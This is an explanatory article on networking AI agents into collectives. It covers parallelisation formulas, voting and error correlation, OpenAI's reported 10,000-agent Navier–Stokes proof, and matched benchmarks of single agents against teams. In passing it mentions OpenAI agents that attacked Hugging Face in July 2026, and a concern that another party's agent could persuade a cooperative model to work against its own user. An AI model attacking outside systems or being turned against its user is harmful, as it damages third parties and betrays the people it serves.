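# Whether humans will network advanced AIs into a more capable collective, and what they gain or lose by it

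## What networking AIs means, and why a group might outperform its members

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI models that work on a task together by exchanging messages or sharing work. Computer scientists studied such groups long before language models existed, but in the last few years the large AI companies have begun building them from the same models that power their chatbots, hoping to get something more capable than any single model. It is still unclear how far developers will take this, and how much money, reliability and human control they will give up to do it.

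By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running code, so it can take many steps towards a task without a human involved in each one. A *collective* is a group of agents that exchange messages or share work (the press usually calls it a "swarm"). *Networking* agents means connecting them so that what one produces can change what another does. Many collectives have an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called "subagents", and combines their results. A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, usually a word or part of one, and token counts are the common measure of how much computation a run used.

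By August 2025, ordinary products were already using groups of agents. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Grok 4 Heavy ran several agents in parallel on the same task, Claude Research coordinated several instances of Claude 4, and the programming tool Claude Code could delegate parts of a job to subagents. Later projects were much bigger. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Wilson Lin, describes how Cursor, a programming tool company, set a group of agents to build a web browser from scratch. The browser succeeded as a proof of concept but was, by Lin's account, nowhere near finished software. Cursor then returned to rebuilding the database program SQLite from its documentation alone, a job its earlier group had struggled with. In September 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents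 had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

### Copies, training and other people's agents

The word "networking" covers three decisions, and different people make them for different reasons.

The easiest way to network AIs is to run several copies of an existing model and write instructions for each one, which requires no retraining. Epoch AI described many 2025 set-ups as fancy prompts and predicted that this would not last.

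A developer can also train the model itself to work in a group. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent reasoning, has said that this was very difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, shared objectives and tools for sending messages. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes one such method in detail. A main agent keeps track of the whole research question and can call a batch of subagents at once, each with a written brief. Training adjusts both roles together, using complete runs of the group. The reward depends on the final outcome of the task, and each subagent's share of the credit depends on what its report contributed. The researchers measure speed but don't reward it directly.

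Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected people to design groups of agents carefully, much as they build a company. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he says he was badly wrong, because AI can learn to organise work too. If he is right, it matters to anyone who wants to limit such groups whether the agents were prompted or trained to cooperate. A developer who dislikes what a prompted team does can delete the prompt, but a trained habit of cooperation presumably stays with the model wherever it is used, including where nobody planned for a group.

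Owners can also let their agents deal with agents that belong to someone else. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* sorts groups by how many agents make the high-level decisions, how many users give instructions and how many companies supply the models. Claude Tag, an agent that a whole team shares in the chat program Slack, takes instructions from several people, who may want different things. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 had many leaders but came from one developer. Pathways AI expects groups that mix companies' models in the near future, and expects their behaviour to be much more complex. No single developer chooses the members of such a group or decides how they are all trained. Understanding AI worries that someone else's agent might talk a cooperative model into working against its own user.

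### Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and the firm as a model

The ambitious version of this idea is usually called collective superintelligence, a name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". He distinguished it from speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Adding members or organising them better improves a collective, which performs best on tasks that can be divided into parts.

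*Are corporations superintelligent*, from AISafety.info, points out that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no employee could do alone, but it counts only as a strong case of collective intelligence. Most developers who run agents together have a lower aim, which is for the group to outperform one copy of the same model.

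*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that a single mind of comparable speed could do anything a collective can do at least as well, because it doesn't have to split the task and needs less communication. The guide considers one exception, that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but mostly withdraws it because a fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. This seems right for ideal minds, but developers can't get such a mind just by adding chips. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) notes that more chips will run more copies at once, but speeding up a single line of computation takes a technological advance such as faster chips. For a developer with a large data centre and a deadline, running a group may be the only way to get extra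 speed.

Most of the evidence that groups can think better than individuals comes from human organisations. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments on the question. Shaw (1932) gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups succeeded far more often. In a game of twenty questions that Taylor and Faust ran in 1952, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. A 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues found that groups good at one kind of task tended to be good at others, and that this depended more on how well the members coordinated than on their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), adds that the benefit of extra members shrinks and can reverse, because coordination takes effort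 that offsets what each new member contributes. Variety among the members also helps only up to a point, after which it causes friction. Many of these experiments tested small groups of people on short tasks. They make it plausible that a group of agents could gain something by working together, but give little indication of how much.

In some ways agents should be easier to organise than employees. Trammell observes that new copies can start with identical weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) and identical contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He also presumes that they will not leave to found a competitor. Human organisations also tend to be slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a large store, where an employee reacts to a shoplifter at the speed of one person, and any cleverness the company contributes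 went into its procedures months or years earlier. A group of AIs that exchange machine-readable messages might have less of this lag, or none.

Agents are also at a disadvantage to employees because copies of a model differ from one another much less than people do. Trammell writes that the biases of such copies are highly correlated, and suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. He asserts this without measuring it, and he expects fine-tuning to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. For now, though, a developer who adds a hundredth copy gains labour but very little new perspective.

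### Where the gain could come from

The simplest way a group can outperform its members is by working in parallel. As AI Impacts puts it, ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one, because no session depends on another. A group can also split up a search of a thousand documents, or tests of forty variants of a program, as long as no test needs the result of another.

Division of labour is harder to apply to machines. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any of its doctors because the doctors spent years learning different things. Copies of one model have all had the same training, so they can specialise only through what they have read since, their tools and their instructions. This may still be very useful. An agent that has spent six hours working on one part of a large program has information that the other copies lack. A developer can also combine different models,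 which makes the group somewhat more like the hospital.

Members can also check one another. In Shaw's experiment, on the two problems nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a software example in which three agents each write part of a change to a program, and each has a 10% chance of making an error. If any error spoils the merged result, it fails with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. Adding a reviewer that catches half of all errors lowers the error rate for each part to 5% and the failure rate to $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Without the reviewer, splitting the job among three fallible agents leaves three places for it to go wrong.

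A group also has more memory than a single model, because each agent has its own *context window*, the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. A long research job overflows a single window. In the set-up of *From Delegation to Coordination*, subagents do much of the reading and the main agent works from their reports, so the group can draw on far more text than any member could hold. Understanding AI calls this a potentially elegant way around the limit.

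When agents divide a task, no single agent considers everything together, a concern that Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI* calls a parallelisation penalty. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* analyses this problem for a task whose $k$ steps must happen in strict order. One agent performs only the $k$ steps, because it already knows its own intermediate results. A team performs the same $k$ steps plus up to $k-1$ handoffs, and each handoff requires a message and loses whatever the message left out. An ordered chain of steps is therefore better left to one agent unless the handoff brings in a new observation or ability.

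### How much faster, and for how much more work

Economists have a compact way to describe what extra workers do for a job, and Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied it to agents. Suppose one agent would finish a task in time $T$. With $N$ agents the work goes $N^{\lambda}$ times as fast, so it takes $T/N^{\lambda}$. The exponent λ (lambda), here called the *parallelisation exponent*, usually lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the task splits perfectly, and at 0 the extra agents make no difference. All $N$ agents are busy for the whole of that shorter time, so the total work is

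$$N \times \frac{T}{N^{\lambda}} = N^{1-\lambda}\,T.$$

Suppose 100 agents share a task that would take one agent 100 hours. If λ is 0.5, the speed-up is $100^{0.5} = 10$, so the group finishes in 10 hours and uses 1,000 agent-hours, ten times what one agent would need. If λ is 0.7, the speed-up is about 25, so the group finishes in about four hours and uses about 400 agent-hours. Ord's estimates of λ for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 0.5 to 0.7. Over that range, a modest increase in λ makes the group more than twice as fast and cuts the agent-hours by more than half.

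The formula comes from models of economic growth, where λ, which economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter, measures how strongly the pace of discovery responds to the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value of 3/4, at which doubling the researchers raises the rate of progress by about 68%. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates how much input is needed to double the output. An exponent of 0.5 requires four times the input, 0.2 requires 32 times, and 0.1 requires 1,024 times.

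Duplication is one reason to expect λ to be below 1. Trammell argues, roughly, that a second copy of a discovery adds no value, whereas a second copy of a car is worth as much as the first. *AgentRxiv* (2025) contains a small example. Its automated "laboratories", each a set of language-model agents, write research papers and build on one another's results. Three laboratories working at once produced 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy on their task, for $279.60. A single laboratory working in sequence produced 40 papers and reached 78.2%, for $92.00. The three together reached their milestones sooner, at about three times the cost. According to the paper, they may have repeated each other's experiments before the results were available.

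Communication also uses up some of a group's effort. According to Brooks's law, an old rule of thumb from software engineering, this overhead grows with the square of the team's size, because the number of possible pairs does. Ten members can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If one of the hundred acts as an orchestrator, the group needs only 99 links, but everything must fit through one context window.

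A more basic objection to the formula is that $N^{\lambda}$ grows without limit whenever λ is above zero, so enough agents could finish any task arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He writes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements require rounds of design and testing that depend on one another. He proposes that a project can use only so many researchers at any given moment, and that better tools for dividing and recombining work raise that limit. Teams of AI agents are one of his examples of such a tool.

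Amdahl's law, from the study of parallel computers, builds a ceiling in from the start. If a fraction $F$ of a task can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then $N$ workers give a speed-up of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-F) + F/N},$$

which never exceeds $1/(1-F)$. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to people working with AI, and identifies the serial part with the novel decisions that a human still has to think through. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) replaces $N$ by $N \times E$, where $E$ is an efficiency below 1, on the grounds that agents coordinate in natural language, which is less precise than the protocols that link processors.

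The two formulas diverge most at the scale developers have now reached. If 95% of a task can run in parallel, Amdahl's law gives 100 agents a speed-up of about 17 (or 14, if $E$ is one half), while λ = 0.5 gives 10. With 10,000 agents, Amdahl's law gives just under 20, while λ = 0.5 gives 100. A value of λ measured on a few dozen agents may therefore be a poor guide to what 10,000 would do.

These effects are hard to tell apart in human science. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science was organised, saying the scientific community could not absorb what it produced. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Either explanation could account for the reported decline. Trammell suggests giving groups of agents of increasing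 size the same well-defined research problem and comparing their progress over a fixed period, which could separate the two explanations for agents.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether a group can do anything that one agent could not. A group saves time on a task that a lone agent would finish in 100 hours. If the lone agent would never finish, $T$ is infinite and λ makes no difference, so any gain must come from checking, division of labour or the extra memory. Naam expects more agents to add much more speed than intelligence. Understanding AI responds that speed can be turned into capability in some fields, especially AI research, because a group that runs experiments sooner also gets the next, better model sooner. Brown does not expect a hundredfold acceleration of AI research any time soon, though he would not rule out a threefold one.

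### Nine votes and one blind spot

Voting can make a group more accurate than any of its members, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Nine agents answer a yes-or-no question without seeing each other's answers, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90.$$

A group of nine mediocre agents therefore performs like one fairly good agent. AI Impacts describes the same effect in human estimates, where random errors tend to cancel. Gordon (1924) had people judge the weight of objects and found that average judgments were more accurate than individual ones, and that larger groups were more accurate than smaller ones.

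The calculation has two conditions. Members must be right more often than not, because a vote amplifies whatever tendency they have. If nine agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 27% of the time. Their errors must also be independent. If nine agents that are each right 70% of the time all err on the same questions, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and one agent would do as well with a ninth of the computation. If they give identical answers on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, the majority is right about 80% of the time.

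Copies of a single model presumably sit somewhere in that middle ground, so it isn't safe to assume the 90% figure for them. The same doubt applies to the reviewer that cut the software failure rate from 27% to 14%. If the reviewer is another copy with the same blind spots as the writers, it catches fewer of the errors that matter. In the worst case, it approves the faulty work and the failure rate returns to 27%.

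Conversation between members can make a group less accurate. Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments with people in which pooling independent judgements improved accuracy, but letting participants see each other's answers narrowed the range of opinion, raised the group's error and made everyone more confident. This complicates the design of a collective, since networking agents means letting one's output change another's. Letting members explore alone first and then connecting them gradually seems to help. In the human studies the review cites, groups that worked this way could do better than groups with any fixed pattern of links.

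## OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a collective of about 10,000 agents had found a flow that blows up.

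Almost everything known about how the agents worked comes from OpenAI's own announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The mathematical papers released with it do not describe any method, according to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on a related question about the same equations.

### From a rumour to a proof in four days

The effort began after people at OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that the rumour was about models from its competitor Anthropic, and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August and considered it significantly more capable than its commercial model GPT-6 Astra. It set the new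 model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two months before, and the company says it monitored and isolated the new run.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and agents could message others in their group. The official problem has four versions. A and B ask for a proof that smooth flow lasts forever, while C and D ask for a proof that it can break down and allow an outside force to push on the fluid. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it didn't have to decide in advance which kind of answer to look for.

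OpenAI also gave the agents some problems it thought were easier. One involved the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and produced a proof that a frictionless fluid can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI says the result surprised it.

The company then decided that Navier–Stokes was its best chance. It moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof in their prompts. During the effort, it also replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. OpenAI told different groups to try different approaches, and after a while it used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and add them to new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.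 Exploring separately and connecting later also seemed to work in the human experiments that Hemmatian and colleagues reviewed, though in OpenAI's effort the people running the experiment decided when to connect the groups.

The proof arrived on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Euler proof alone took about 50 hours, so the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes probably lasted less than 40 hours.

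The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it looks like spaghetti, spinning faster as it shrinks. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain the difficulty. A collapsing vortex of this kind almost satisfies the equations, but leaves a residue that itself becomes infinite at the moment of blowup. An infinite outside force could supply the residue, but that would be cheating, because the problem requires the force to stay smooth. The proof adds small, rapidly oscillating currents, called pulses, whose average effect cancels most of the residue. Further rounds of correction shrink what is left, until a smooth force can account for the remainder. If the blowup happens at time $t = 1$, the highest speed in the fluid just before then is at least

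$$c\,(1-t)^{-(1+\delta)/2},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and δ is a small positive number below 1/200. This grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, although the total energy of the fluid stays finite.

### What 10,000 agents did on average

OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens in the work on Navier–Stokes. For 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. Over 88 hours, each agent would have written about 41 tokens a second and sent a message about every 20 minutes. These averages are rough because 10,000 is only an order-of-magnitude figure and some agents presumably joined late.

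Even so, the averages suggest that the agents spent little of their effort writing to each other. They produced about 48,000 tokens for every message sent. If a typical message was 500 tokens long (OpenAI gives no figure), messages made up about 1% of the output. A group of 10,000 contains about 50 million possible pairs, so there was one message for every 18 or 19 pairs. Whatever its structure, the group avoided the worst case of Brooks's law, in which every pair has to communicate separately. The effort spent reading messages is harder to judge, because one message may have gone to thousands of agents and OpenAI did not publish the number of tokens its agents read.

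### How far people have checked the proof

After the agents finished, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean check is very strong evidence, but only for the exact statement written in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians intended.

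The formal proof also differs from the 166-page written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one lemma, the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and takes a different route. A later estimate of the effect of pressure differs in both content and argument. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that the Lean check does not verify the written proof, which still needs ordinary peer review.

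That review has been slow. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans". Lei and Ren of Fudan University have done the most to change this. By November they had written two readable papers that work through the whole construction, with some steps done differently. They claim no original contribution.

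On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, still referred to "claims" and explained that the institute's rules require both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. A solution must also have been in print for at least two years before the institute will consider it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying BBC News, reported in early December that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes proof with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

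The theorem is therefore very probably true, and humans have made good progress in understanding its proof but have not finished. OpenAI's result does not settle the version without an outside force, which many people regard as the real problem. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claimed a blowup without force, but Hindustan Times reported that they had not yet released a data file needed to check it fully.

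The Lean check matters for judging the collective as well as the theorem. Copies of one model share blind spots, so all 10,000 agents could accept a bad argument, but Lean would still reject it. Few other kinds of work have such a reliable mechanical check, so the success of a very large group in mathematics may not carry over to, say, business strategy or medical research.

### What it cost, and who could pay

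OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million. The company has not published an exact cost.

An outside calculation gives a similar answer. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems together would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. These figures exclude the text the agents read, and the agents ran on a different model that had no public price.

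The run may have cost OpenAI much less than it would charge a customer. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite an outside estimate that a customer would pay several million to about ten million dollars, depending on how much text the agents read, and that OpenAI's own computing cost close to one million. The last figure is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with the "millions" that OpenAI's executives mentioned, unless they were using something closer to list prices. Either way, the run probably cost at least as much as the prize, which OpenAI says it will not claim.

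A government, a large company or a rich foundation could pay $6.5 million for an important result, but most university departments could not, especially for an attempt that might fail. Even with the money, nobody outside OpenAI could buy access to the model in September. The company also had the computers to run thousands of copies at once and could take them off other problems within days. Axios asked what happens when the company that sells scientists their research tools can also compete with them using far more resources. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) included open access to research tools among the questions that follow from the result. By December the large technology companies were spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for mathematical results, according to Geekweek's Polish report *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne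 z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*

Many more people can afford smaller collectives. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made a large advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The previous best proof showed this for about 42% of those points, and the new one showed it for more than 66%. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. That much text would cost about $1,550 at Astra's price, and three average agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote more. The two problems differ too much for this to show which approach was more efficient, but an important result evidently doesn't always need thousands of agents.

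Cheap collectives create a different problem for the people who read their output. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available agents a few research topics and no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers expected to need at least several months to review them.

Rumours may also make this kind of spending more common. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where hearing that a flaw exists can prompt someone to set agents looking for it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for about a year when word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on drafts the pair kept in Codex. OpenAI denies that it did.

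### What the networking added

Some of what contributed to the proof had nothing to do with networking. Giving different versions of the problem to different groups requires no communication between agents. OpenAI's staff passed on the Euler proof in a prompt, and could have given the same prompt to a single agent. The model improved partway through, and the agents had decades of published mathematics to read. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already shown that related equations can blow up under rougher forces, although Lei and Ren describe OpenAI's mechanism as a different one.

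The networking consisted of messages within each group and the merging of insights between groups. Both could have been valuable, since an agent that learns an approach has failed can stop trying it, and one group may have a partial result that another needs. OpenAI's account doesn't describe what the messages contained, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

OpenAI's Noam Brown thinks the networking contributed little. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, according to Understanding AI. He credited the underlying model. He also said that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not run the comparison because it was too expensive.

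Brown's view deserves some weight, because he is the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent work and might be expected to exaggerate its importance. But OpenAI also has an interest in advertising its next model, and his figure is an estimate that nobody has checked by measurement. It also isn't clear what a percentage of credit would mean here. If a weaker model would have failed with any number of agents, and the strong model would have needed years by itself, then the quick result depended on both the strong model and the many agents, and there is no natural way to divide the credit between them.

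Formulas for parallel work give a rough idea of what OpenAI may have gained from the extra agents. On Ord's estimates of the parallelisation exponent, λ = 0.5 to 0.7, cutting the group from 10,000 agents to 1,000 would make the work three to five times slower. The proof would have taken roughly 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, and used between a third and a half of the tokens. OpenAI would have paid an extra $3 million to $4.5 million, at list prices, to save one or two weeks. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, if 95% of the work could run in parallel, 1,000 agents would have taken only about an hour and a half longer than 10,000 and cost about a tenth as much. That would fit Brown's guess that 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well. Both calculations are only illustrative, since Ord's range comes from another model and the 95% is an example.

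A lone agent might never have found the proof, though Understanding AI suggests that Brown may think a single copy would have done so eventually. At the speed of an average agent in the run, one copy would take about a century to write 130 billion tokens. Much of that text was presumably duplication or dead ends that a lone agent could have skipped, and Ord's range implies one to six years. That shorter estimate still assumes the agent could keep track of such a long project without help, which may be one of the tasks that require a group.

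OpenAI's run is good evidence that a leading developer will network thousands of agents when it wants a result quickly and has the computers to do it. It also shows that such a group can produce a major theorem in under four days. It is unclear whether the theorem required a collective, because nothing in the run separates the effect of the group from that of the model. It is also unclear how often a group of this size would succeed, because OpenAI started on all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, after moving agents away from the rest.

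A fair test would give the final version of the model the same Euler proof and the same budget of tokens in several arrangements: 10,000 agents that can exchange messages, 10,000 that can't, and much smaller groups given more time. Each run would cost about another $6.5 million at list prices. OpenAI would also have to keep the published proof out of the agents' copy of the internet and out of the model's training, so that the agents couldn't look it up or recall it.

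## Tests of one agent against a team on the same work

Nobody has rerun the Navier–Stokes problem with the same model and fewer agents, but since 2025 researchers have made that kind of comparison on problems that cost less to run. It is hard to make the comparison fair. In June 2025 Anthropic described the group of agents behind Claude Research, which Epoch AI reports outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. But Anthropic says such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. The group therefore had nearly four times the computation of a single agent, which might also have done much better with that much.

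A *matched comparison* gives one agent and the team the same budget. The budget can be tokens, money or time, and the choice can change which one does better. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) warns against relying on clock time, because a team can use more computation than one agent in the same time. A single agent can use a larger budget to work for longer, or to start afresh several times and keep its best attempt, and a team may beat one of these approaches but lose to the other.

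### The first matched tests

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 paper led by Google researchers, compared a single agent with several kinds of team under equal token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator scored about 80% higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. This is what one would expect if each handoff loses information. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

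Stanford researchers found that a single agent nearly always did at least as well as a team when both used the same amount of computation, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. They ran four models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that require several steps of reasoning, and compared one agent with five kinds of team, including chains and debates. Structured teams did better than the single agent when the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, apparently because dividing the work helped to filter out the noise. Teams also helped weaker models more than strong ones.

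A similar result came from ALFWorld, a set of household chores that an agent carries out in text. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team with three roles, and counted every call to the model against the budget. The team led by 1.5 percentage points on 134 test tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then let the team use two to three times as much computation, and the team and the single agent each succeeded on 73.9% of the tasks.

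The Stanford conclusion no longer holds as a general rule for newer models and longer tasks. The researchers tested models no stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, on text questions without tools. Agents now work on jobs that last for hours, where a single agent can fill its context window or get stuck, and teams did better in several matched tests from late 2026. The narrower finding that a team adds little where one agent already does well has held up better. *TeamBench* (May 2026) found that teams helped when single agents struggled and did harm when single agents already performed well.

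Models have also become better at working together. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. The largest groups of the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but resolved few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because their agents worked in separate files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files and merged its work. All the games were bad, so better coordination did not yet produce a better game.

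Results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, also suggest that newer models gain more from working in a group. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, gives scores of 83.73% for the best single agent and 86.57% for a group. For the later Mythos 5, R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's figures as 88.0% and 93.3%. Using a group therefore reduced failures by about 17% with Opus 4.6 and about 44% with Mythos 5. If the groups used more tokens than the single agents, some of this improvement came from the extra computation.

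### Ten teams of ten

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most thorough matched tests of recent agents. The 12 long tasks included formal mathematics, finding ways to exploit a browser, and speeding up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could ask an automatic scorer to grade its attempts. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is small by current standards.

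With a budget of 100 agents, the researchers compared three arrangements: 100 agents working separately, ten separate teams of ten with a forum inside each team, and a single team of 100, which they tried on four of the 12 tasks. In the first two arrangements, they kept the result of the best agent or team. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. On two of those four, the team of 100 did worse than the best of the 100 separate agents.

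Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of luck. Suppose a budget of $B$ agents pays for $B/k$ teams of size $k$. If the scores of such teams follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the best of them will on average score

$$\mu_k + \sigma_k\, a_{B/k},$$

where $a_N$ is the average height of the best of $N$ draws above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred.

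On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best of 100 agents is therefore $52.1 + 11.8 \times 2.51$, or about 82, and the expected best of ten teams is $79.0 + 8.5 \times 1.54$, or about 92. The 100 agents get more chances at a lucky run, but this doesn't make up for their lower average. A single team of 100 gets only one chance, so its expected score is just its average, and average scores fell on all four tasks as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents.

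The model correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It fails when scores are far from normally distributed, for example when many runs fail completely.

The formula also shows why adding more attempts soon becomes an inefficient way to improve results. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises $a_N$ by almost 1, but going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only about 0.73. Naam calls returns like these "sub-logarithmic", meaning that each tenfold increase in input adds less than the last. He argues that the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic returns at best for solving harder problems.

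The agents' forum posts give some idea of why ten did well and 100 did badly. Agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it had scored, so others could avoid failures and build on successes. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying like this helps a small team but pulls a large one towards a single approach. The experiments in which people shared answers too early found something similar.

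The evidence against very large teams is weaker than the evidence for small ones. Each team size above ten had only one to five runs per task, and in teams of 64 and 100 the forum's index listed only new and unread posts. Large teams might do better with an improved forum or a model trained to work in large groups. The method also needs a reliable automatic scorer to pick the best team.

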